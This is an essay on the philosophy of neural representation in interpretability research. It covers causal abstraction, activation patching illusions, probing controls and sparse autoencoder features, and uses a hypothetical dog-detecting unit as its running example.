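L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and then translating its states must give the same states as running the algorithm under the translated intervention.

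One step of the algorithm may correspond to several units. Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand in which two units compare the first two inputs, x₁ and x₂:

H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The inputs match exactly when H₁ = H₂, because both are then zero. Anyone who studied H₁ alone would find that it is zero both when the inputs match and when x₂ is larger, and might never think of sameness. In a network that learned the task by training, earlier work found no grouping of units that fitted the algorithm. The researchers found a fit only after rotating the layer's activation space, so that each variable corresponded to mixtures of many units. Their method, *distributed alignment search*, trains the rotation until patched runs give the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

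### Content and error in causal abstraction

To give B₂ a content, Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs already stand for shapes and faces and that the output stands for "yes" or "no". They can then infer the content of the intermediate steps from their causal role. B₂ carries information about whether the faces match, and the answer depends on B₂. B₂ can also be wrong. If both faces are smiling and someone sets it to 0, the answer is wrong. The network activations that correspond to B₂ inherit its content.

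A real network will fit the algorithm only approximately. Suppose one pair of different faces puts the network into the state it usually has for matching faces, and the network gives the wrong answer. We could naturally say that the network misrepresented the faces as matching. We could also write a second algorithm, identical except that its version of B₂ counts this one pair as a match too. The second algorithm fits the network perfectly, and on that reading the network made no mistake about the faces. The disjunction problem therefore arises for algorithms as well as for concepts.

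Geiger and colleagues reply that the less accurate algorithm may explain more. It may be simpler, which should help with prediction, or the system may tend to correct itself toward it, as in Buckner's theory. They accept that error in states like these seems to depend on sometimes preferring a less accurate algorithm. I find this plausible, but it means that interventions alone don't settle the matter. Someone who claims that U represents dogs likewise has to argue that this interpretation explains enough to justify accepting U's ten misses.

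Harding has a more specific worry about copying states from other inputs. Copying shows what would have happened if the network had been in the state it has for the second input, but that state may not represent the property correctly. For example, an investigator who wants to give U the value for "dog" might copy a 0 from a picture of a dog without visible fur.

### Finite lists and imperfect stand-ins

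The control condition covers every other property, but nobody can train a probe for every property. Harding recommends a long list of properties to probe for, since probes take little compute to train, with suggestions from subject experts or even from the model itself. She also recommends changing the vector as little as possible, in the hope of leaving unlisted properties unchanged. A network may use some properties that match no existing human concept, so nobody would think to list them.

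Suppose the layer containing U also carries information about ear shape, which isn't on the list. An intervention meant to remove "dog" might scramble that information as well, and if the answers got worse, the investigator would wrongly attribute this to the loss of "dog". To catch this error, Harding suggests comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size and trying it on inputs for which the property is irrelevant. If the output gets worse on those inputs too, the intervention has changed something else.

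The probes can also mislead in the other direction. If the later layers read a property in a way that no probe on the list does, an intervention can make every probe uncertain without affecting the network. Harding cites a case in which researchers could still train a non-linear probe to recover a property after iterative null space projection had removed what linear probes could read. More powerful probes don't fully solve the problem, because the activations preserve so much of the input that a powerful enough probe may learn the task itself. One check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly reassigned labels. If it does well on those too, it can succeed by memorising.

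As with ablation, later layers can compensate for a change or exaggerate it. Harding suggests looking at how the prediction changes at each later layer, not just at the final answer.

### When patching creates an effect

Researchers often patch only one direction in an activation vector, because they suspect that the direction carries one concept. If v is a direction of length 1, they replace h with

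h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

where h′ is the vector from the other input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can work perfectly on a direction that the network never uses.

Their smallest example has three hidden units. Given a number x, the network computes

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

so its output is always x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third does any work. Now patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, copying from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves exactly as if v carried its input. In fact, the patch has taken a difference in the idle first unit and used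 it to switch on the dormant second one.

Makelov and colleagues believe they found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that components in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that components in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. A block of 3,072 units in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in that block and another in the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference is gone.

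| What they patched | Fall in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% |
| The learned direction in the block | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction within the block removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't influence later layers. A genuine signal shouldn't need that part. They do consider the direction in the residual stream faithful to how the model works, partly because it fits what was already known about the mechanism.

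Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues dispute the claim about a dormant pathway, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026). Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that in the three-unit network the distinction depends on the choice of axes. If the hidden layer's axes are rotated, the supposedly illusory direction drives the output and the others look idle or dormant. They think real models are different, because such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

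Tanyel and Ayvaz explain, without relying on that distinction, how patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching all of it. They prove that when we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. In the three-unit network the sum is exact. Patching from 5 into 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, patching the third unit raises it by 4, and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. The total is 4, the same as the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state if patching the remaining directions moves the output the opposite way.

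Training that rewards larger effects favors such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction this way in the last state before the output of one small language model. On a film review task, patching that direction moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. Across fourteen models, they brought the effect close to that of patching the whole state by changing only the training goal. Instead of making the desired answer as probable as possible, they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input. They recommend always reporting the effect of patching the whole state, because that involves no training.

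An effect larger than the whole state's doesn't by itself show that a direction is spurious. Both learned directions in GPT-2 Small have larger effects than the whole states they belong to, and Makelov and colleagues accept one of them. But such an effect still matters to a researcher who gives up on U and searches its layer for a "dog" direction, because she may find one that changes the answers as she hoped and still not know whether the network was using it before she intervened.

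### When almost any algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations as translations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no restriction on the translation, almost any algorithm is an abstraction of almost any network. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer, that every output is reachable from every layer, that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers, and that the network solves the task. The second assumption helps explain why the result holds. If each input produces its own activations in a layer, a complicated enough translation can identify the input from them and return whatever activations will produce the desired output.

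Geiger and colleagues have a small example of how a translation can make an idle part look busy. Consider a circuit for the equality task with two inner variables:

- D₁ is 1 if the shapes match.
- D₂ is 1 if the answer to the whole task is "yes", and the circuit's output copies D₂.

D₁ has no effect on anything. But if we define B₁ as D₁ and B₂ as 1 whenever D₁ = D₂, then B₂ is 1 exactly when the faces match, and the answer is "yes" exactly when B₁ = B₂. Under this translation the circuit carries out the three-step algorithm, and D₁ is an essential part of it. However, intervening on B₁ now means changing the rule for computing D₂ as well as the value of D₁.

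Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such translations can be learned. They reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% on the equality task in a small network with random weights, and nearly 100% on the task with Mary and John in untrained language models. These networks can't do the tasks, so the results go beyond what the theorem covers. They could also make the algorithm fit the two smallest language models they used, which never learn the task.

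This flexibility has limits. For one of the algorithms Sutter and colleagues tried on the equality task, accuracy never rose much above 50%, which they attribute to the limited capacity of their translations. Accuracy was also low when they trained a translation on one set of names and tested it on another. As the language model learned, linear translations followed its actual ability much more closely than nonlinear ones did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear translations, and even linear ones sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

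Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They think a network that fits an algorithm only under a bizarre translation still implements it in a minimal sense, because the translation tells us how to control the network. But they think such an implementation lacks explanatory value. We usually want to know what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried. If a child has learned to compare faces in the equality task and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the three-step algorithm predicts that she will also be able to compare arrows. If she can't, whatever corresponds to B₂ represents at most sameness of faces, not sameness in general. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how a language model would handle new versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

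This is a good reason to distrust a translation that works only on familiar names. It helps less with U, because neither "dog" nor "furry dog" is tied to particular pictures.

### Principles for drawing conclusions

Hu and colleagues propose principles to stop researchers from claiming more than an experiment supports. They start with measurement, because the method can affect the result. Activation patching, for example, can give different results depending on how the researcher alters the input and scores the output. The results for U likewise depend on whether the researcher uses the original or the swapped collection.

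Two of their five further principles have already come up: decodable information may play no part in the computation, and a component can matter to the output without our knowing what it does. The other three are these:

- The choice of what to study, such as a unit, a direction or a whole layer, is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence.
- Knowing what each component does leaves open how they depend on each other.
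- An explanation should be checked for what stays the same across conditions, and the check may show that the researcher was studying the wrong thing.

Brain studies provide evidence for several of these. Experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. When mice prepare a movement, activity in both halves of the brain predicts it. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover in time. Each half can evidently restore the other, which the experimenters couldn't have learned by silencing only one.

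Harding's tests address the principle about use, and her control condition helps establish what a component does. Comparing the predictions of rival accounts can establish more. For instance, if a unit like W covers the dogs without visible fur, silencing U should not change the answers about those dogs. None of the principles determines which of two concepts is the referent when both accounts make the same predictions.

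For U, the principle about what to study seems the most useful. The control condition failed because U is a single number, which a more careful intervention could not have changed. Hu and colleagues also cite work on sparse autoencoders, algorithms that search a layer's activity for learned features. When researchers retrained them from different starting points, individual features could be unstable, but the larger subspaces that the features occupied were reproducible. A claim about what a layer represents may therefore still hold under a different method, even if that method yields nothing that corresponds to a particular unit.

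## Must a unit have a single content at all?

Most of the theories discussed so far assume that a state is about one thing and disagree over what determines which thing that is. Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, thinks that what neuroscientists say a brain state is about depends largely on their own purposes. In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) reconstructs her argument to answer it.

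### Content as a gloss

Suppose a neural state occurs when someone sees a face, and also varies with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line. According to Egan, scientists who say the state represents faces choose "face" because their readers want to know how people recognise faces. "Two dots above a curved line" would also fit the recordings, but readers would find it harder to see why the research mattered.

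Egan calls such a label a *gloss*. She contrasts it with the *theory proper*, which explains how the system performs its task. The theory proper describes the mathematical function the system computes and the structures and steps that compute it. It also includes what the system's states reliably vary with in normal surroundings. Egan thinks this is enough to explain why the system succeeds and why it sometimes fails.

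She sets two conditions for content to belong to the theory proper. Scientists must tell states apart partly by their content, so that a change in content would be a change in the system, and the content must be fixed by a natural relation rather than by a scientist's convenience. She argues that content meets neither condition. The edge detectors in a standard theory of vision, for example, compute a certain function of brightness and could go on computing it if their content changed.

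The two networks with identical weights, one trained to find dogs and the other to find fur, fit her argument well. If training history determines content, U represents different things in the two networks, even though the networks work the same way.

A researcher who agreed with Egan would report U's weights, its connections and how often it fires at each kind of picture. She might call it the dog unit because she is studying how the network finds dogs. In a paper about texture she could call it the furry-dog unit, and neither name would be a mistake. She could still help an engineer repair the network. It misclassifies the ten dogs without visible fur because U does not fire and nothing else makes up for it, so the engineer can retrain the earlier layers or add a unit like W, whichever is easier, without deciding which part made the error.

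### A reply from face cells

Heemskerk, who elsewhere defends the maxMI theory, accepts Egan's two conditions and argues that some neuroscience meets them. His example is a 2017 study of face cells in macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. They marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces and found the 25 combinations of landmark positions that varied most. One combination involved the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. They described appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin, with 25 more numbers. A face then becomes a list of 50 numbers, s₁ to s₅₀, and each cell's response depends on a weighted sum:

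w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅₀s₅₀

Some cells give most weight to shape and others to appearance. Both kinds compute the same function, so Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguish them by content.

An obvious objection is that the weights differ, so the functions differ too. Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle determines a cell's weights. Unless we say that certain numbers describe the shape of a face, we can learn very little from the weights about how the cell helps to recognise one. This seems right, but Egan's theory proper already includes facts about what states vary with, and she could count the landmarks among those facts.

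Heemskerk thinks those facts are too numerous to determine what a unit represents. Faces tend to occur with hands, for instance, but hands play no part in recognising faces. He therefore limits content, as maxMI does, to what earlier stages can tell apart and later stages can decode. If a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, an experimenter with a clock could use it to detect "grue", which philosophers define as green if seen before a certain date and blue if seen after it. But if the next neurons respond to every rate above 50 as they would to 50, the system can't detect grue, so the neuron doesn't represent it.

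He argues that, with this limit, a change in content does change the system. Suppose all faces became as flat as a mannequin's but each gave off its own sound, and the shape cells came to carry information about the sounds. Either the animal could no longer recognise faces, or its brain would recognise them by a different method.

He defends content but gives up some familiar labels. Chang and Tsao never define "face" precisely enough to test, so he agrees with Egan that calling these cells representations of faces is a gloss. On his account, the cells represent particular arrangements of landmarks. He also accepts that some indeterminacy remains, as scientists do when several mathematical functions fit the same neuron.

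By this standard, "dog" is a gloss on U until someone defines it in measurable terms. For the simplified version of U that adds two inputs, a researcher could write, "U fires when the scores for furry texture and dog-like face add up to at least 1.5", and then define the scores. She would also need evidence that later layers can read the result. Her description would predict U's behaviour better than "dog" does, but it would also count U's firing at the fox and at the swirl of brushstrokes as correct, since both reach 1.5. The more closely a technical definition matches what makes a unit fire, the fewer of the unit's responses can count as errors.

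### Two contents in one state

In *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, Hacohen and Vishne start from cases in which neuroscientists say that one state represents two things. In a 2013 experiment by Mante and colleagues, two monkeys watched a field of red and green dots, some of which moved together to the left or right. A cue indicated whether to report the main direction or the main colour. Most neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded to some mixture of motion, colour, the cue and the monkey's choice. Across the population, however, activity varied with motion and with colour along roughly perpendicular directions, so an experimenter could read both from the same firing rates.

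This creates a puzzle because Hacohen and Vishne hold that representation is exclusive. They compare it to legal marriage, which most countries limit to one spouse, and contrast it with friendship. If a state occurs for a green dot moving left, it is wrong if it represents "red" but right if it represents "red or moving left". Likewise, a state that occurs for one of the ten dogs without visible fur is right if it represents "dog" but wrong if it represents "furry dog".

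Hacohen and Vishne say the monkey's neurons can represent colour relative to one task and motion relative to another, just as a person could have two legal spouses if each marriage counted in only one country. Natural facts, such as two histories of selection, might supply both tasks. But they would supply both together, and nothing in nature singles out one. Researchers single one out when they concentrate on colour or on motion, so the content depends partly on them.

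The last step, from relative content to subjective content, is open to doubt. A marriage that is valid in one country is valid there whether or not anyone is thinking about that country. Similarly, if a state has one function in judging colour and another in judging motion, a researcher's interest seems to determine which fact she reports, not whether it is a fact. Hacohen and Vishne answer with a case in which someone has a different spouse in each of two countries, and the countries unite. The new country's law doesn't allow two spouses, so neither marriage survives. This shows that "What does this state represent?" may have no answer until someone says relative to what, but it doesn't show that the answer is subjective after that.

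One could also avoid the puzzle by treating the population's position along each direction as a separate vehicle. Hacohen and Vishne count the whole population as one vehicle, but they also say it can be wrong about one feature while being right about the other, as we would expect if there were two vehicles.

U has only one value, so it can't encode two properties along perpendicular directions, but the network could use it for two tasks. Suppose two outputs depend on U, one indicating whether there is a dog and the other warning people with allergies about fur. On this view, one researcher could write, "In our study of how the network finds dogs, U represents dogs", and another, studying the allergy warning, could write that U represents fur. Neither should write that U represents both without mentioning the tasks.

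### When two properties won't come apart

Harding has a narrower reason for doubt. Her tests include a control condition, which requires that changing the information about one property leave the estimates for others unchanged. She suggests that if two properties are correlated in the training data and investigators can't control for either while changing the other, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which one the network represents.

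Correlation between two properties doesn't settle whether they share a vehicle. Harding points out that correlated properties can have different vehicles, and that one vehicle can carry two unrelated properties, such as a grammatical one and a semantic one. To find out how closely a layer ties two properties together, she suggests randomly changing its activations and comparing how the outputs of each property's probe change.

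For U, the estimates for "dog" and "fur" change together every time. A researcher following Harding might conclude that the answers depend on U, but that there may be no fact about whether U represents dogs or fur, because the researcher could not change its information about one without changing its information about the other.

The second half of that sentence goes further than the test on U supports. The control condition failed because U is a single number, and the rest of the layer may encode the two properties separately, so this could be underdetermination rather than indeterminacy. "Dog" and "undetached dog-part" are better candidates for indeterminacy, because no picture and no change to the activations could separate them.

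### Three ways to use the word "represents"

Some of these disagreements may arise because people use "representation" to mean different things. Baker and colleagues distinguish three notions of representation common in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy.

In the first sense, a representation is any state that carries *information* about something. A person's heart rate represents their excitement, and each layer of a network represents its input. We shouldn't expect a representation in this sense to have only one content.

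On the second view, the information must be *usable*, meaning that it is relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could plausibly read, or both. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but a simple decoder can't extract it. By the data-processing inequality, later stages can't add information about the object, but they can add usable information by making what is there easier to extract. This gives an investigator a reason to study U rather than the pixels.

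Usability also allows for error. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds to electrical outlets that look like faces exactly as it responds to real faces. If we treat the response only as information, it represents "face or face-like object" and is never wrong. If we assume that the task is to identify other people, it represents faces and is wrong about the outlets. Someone who assumes a different task can assign a different content without disagreeing with us about anything in the brain.

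On the third notion, the system must actually *use* the state. The state has to have the right effects, so an assumed task is no longer enough. But one state can have several effects, and its role can change. For example, a brain area that may have evolved to represent faces and objects now helps people read words. Baker and colleagues add that the effects alone don't determine the content, which still depends on a theory of the system's goals.

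| Notion | How many contents? | What a researcher could write about U |
|---|---|---|
| Information | As many as there are things U varies with | "U represents dogs, fur and furry dogs." |
| Usable | One for each assumed task and decoder | "A later layer could find dogs from U with 99% accuracy." |
| Used | One for each role, given a theory of the network's goals | "The network answers 'dog' because U fires, and it misses ten dogs because U is silent." |

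Baker and colleagues don't rank the three, since each suits different research. But readers can easily mistake one for another. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some researchers said they think of representations in a more demanding sense than the one their publications support, and none said the reverse.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept*, think scientists have to accept the ambiguity for now. Retinal cells respond to pressure as well as light, which is why people see flashes when they press on their eyes. Scientists say the cells represent light because their response to light helps explain vision. For most cognitive abilities, nobody yet knows what will explain them, and it may not be single neurons. A researcher who took this view would treat "U represents dogs" as a provisional label and be ready to drop U as well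 as the word "dogs".

### Is a single unit the right vehicle?

We have good reasons to consider dropping U. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that people consider unrelated. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. If a neuron fires for both dogs and bridges, it may not represent either one on its own, just as the letter "a" does not stand for any one word.

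A content can also be spread over several units, none of which carries it alone. Hacohen and Vishne give an example with two neurons and two features. If dog and fur are the features, each with the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, the activations are

n₁ = ½ dog + ½ fur

n₂ = ½ dog − ½ fur

| Picture | n₁ | n₂ | n₁ + n₂ (dog) | n₁ − n₂ (fur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furry dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
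| Dog without visible fur | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Fur rug | ½ | −½ | 0 | 1 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum always indicates whether there is a dog, and the difference always indicates whether there is fur. Neither neuron can indicate both alone. For example, n₁ has the same value for a hairless dog and a fur rug. If an investigator looks only at n₁ and counts it as firing when it exceeds ¾, it fires only at furry dogs, just like U. She would then report a furry-dog unit, even though the layer represents dogs and fur separately. If U came from a layer like this, it would be sensible to say that the layer represents dogs and fur along different directions and that U contributes to both.

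*DUNE* (2026) instead divides a unit into smaller ones. For each strong activation, the method calculates how much every unit in the previous layer contributed. It groups similar patterns of contribution and replaces the original unit with one subunit for each group. The subunits' activations add up exactly to the original's. This could separate the dogs from the bridges, but if one subunit then fires only for furry dogs, we have the same problem with it as we had with U.

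### The same question about learned features

Many researchers now study features that a *sparse autoencoder* finds in a layer, instead of single neurons. The autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds the layer's activity x as a weighted sum of directions dᵢ:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The number fᵢ(x) measures how active feature i is on that input, and b is a constant. Training minimises the error in x̂ plus a penalty for having many features active at once. The set of features is called a dictionary, and the researcher chooses its size.

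Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find one correct set of features. They trained eight on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and added individual features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Some additions improved the reconstruction because they captured information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others tended to make the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller dictionary already captured. Some of these redundant features resembled several features in the smaller dictionary, as if the larger dictionary had merged them.

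The team then trained further autoencoders on the directions the first ones had found. A feature for "Einstein" broke down into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So the features in a large dictionary can sometimes be broken down further.

The penalty for active features helps explain this. Leask and colleagues give the example of coloured shapes, where a feature for "blue square" can replace separate features for "blue" and "square". In the original thousand pictures, separate features for "dog" and "fur" are active 200 + 290 = 490 times. Features for "furry dog", "dog without visible fur" and "fur without a dog" are active 190 + 10 + 100 = 300 times. If the layer's activity is just a dog direction plus a fur direction, both dictionaries rebuild it perfectly, so the penalty favours the one with a furry-dog feature, provided there is room for a third feature.

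Whether the investigator finds "dog" or "furry dog" could therefore depend on the dictionary size, which Leask and colleagues call subjective. They recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. This resembles Egan's view, except that the researcher's purposes help determine the vehicle as well as the label. The network's own computation could still favor one answer. For example, later layers might use the dog direction but not the fur direction. Interventions could show that, but the autoencoder's training doesn't take later layers into account.

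*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two true features always co-occur in the data, no method that only learns to reconstruct the activity can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if the layer had one direction for furry dogs and another for collars, the autoencoder trained on pictures from the dog show could merge them into one feature.

Deciding when a learned feature is wrong is no easier than it was for U. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) finds that features in a model for images and text are less consistent on images, scoring 0.492 at one layer compared with 0.869 on text. It says that a feature for an object may "erroneously" be active on unrelated parts of a picture that share low-level properties with the object. But this activity is an error only if the feature represents the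 object rather than those low-level properties.

A better score for consistency wouldn't settle this either. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call a feature monosemantic if it is active for one coherent concept rather than several unrelated ones. Across hundreds of autoencoders, they found that the features contributing most to the activity were systematically harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest, which averages over all the features had hidden. They also say that evidence of monosemanticity depends on how finely one divides concepts and which inputs one tests. They note that an image patch showing a dog's ear could stand for the ear's shape, its colour, its texture or ears in general, and they accept this because the options are few and closely related. "Dog" and "furry dog" are closely related too, so a learned feature could pass as monosemantic even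 if it were unclear which of the two it represents.
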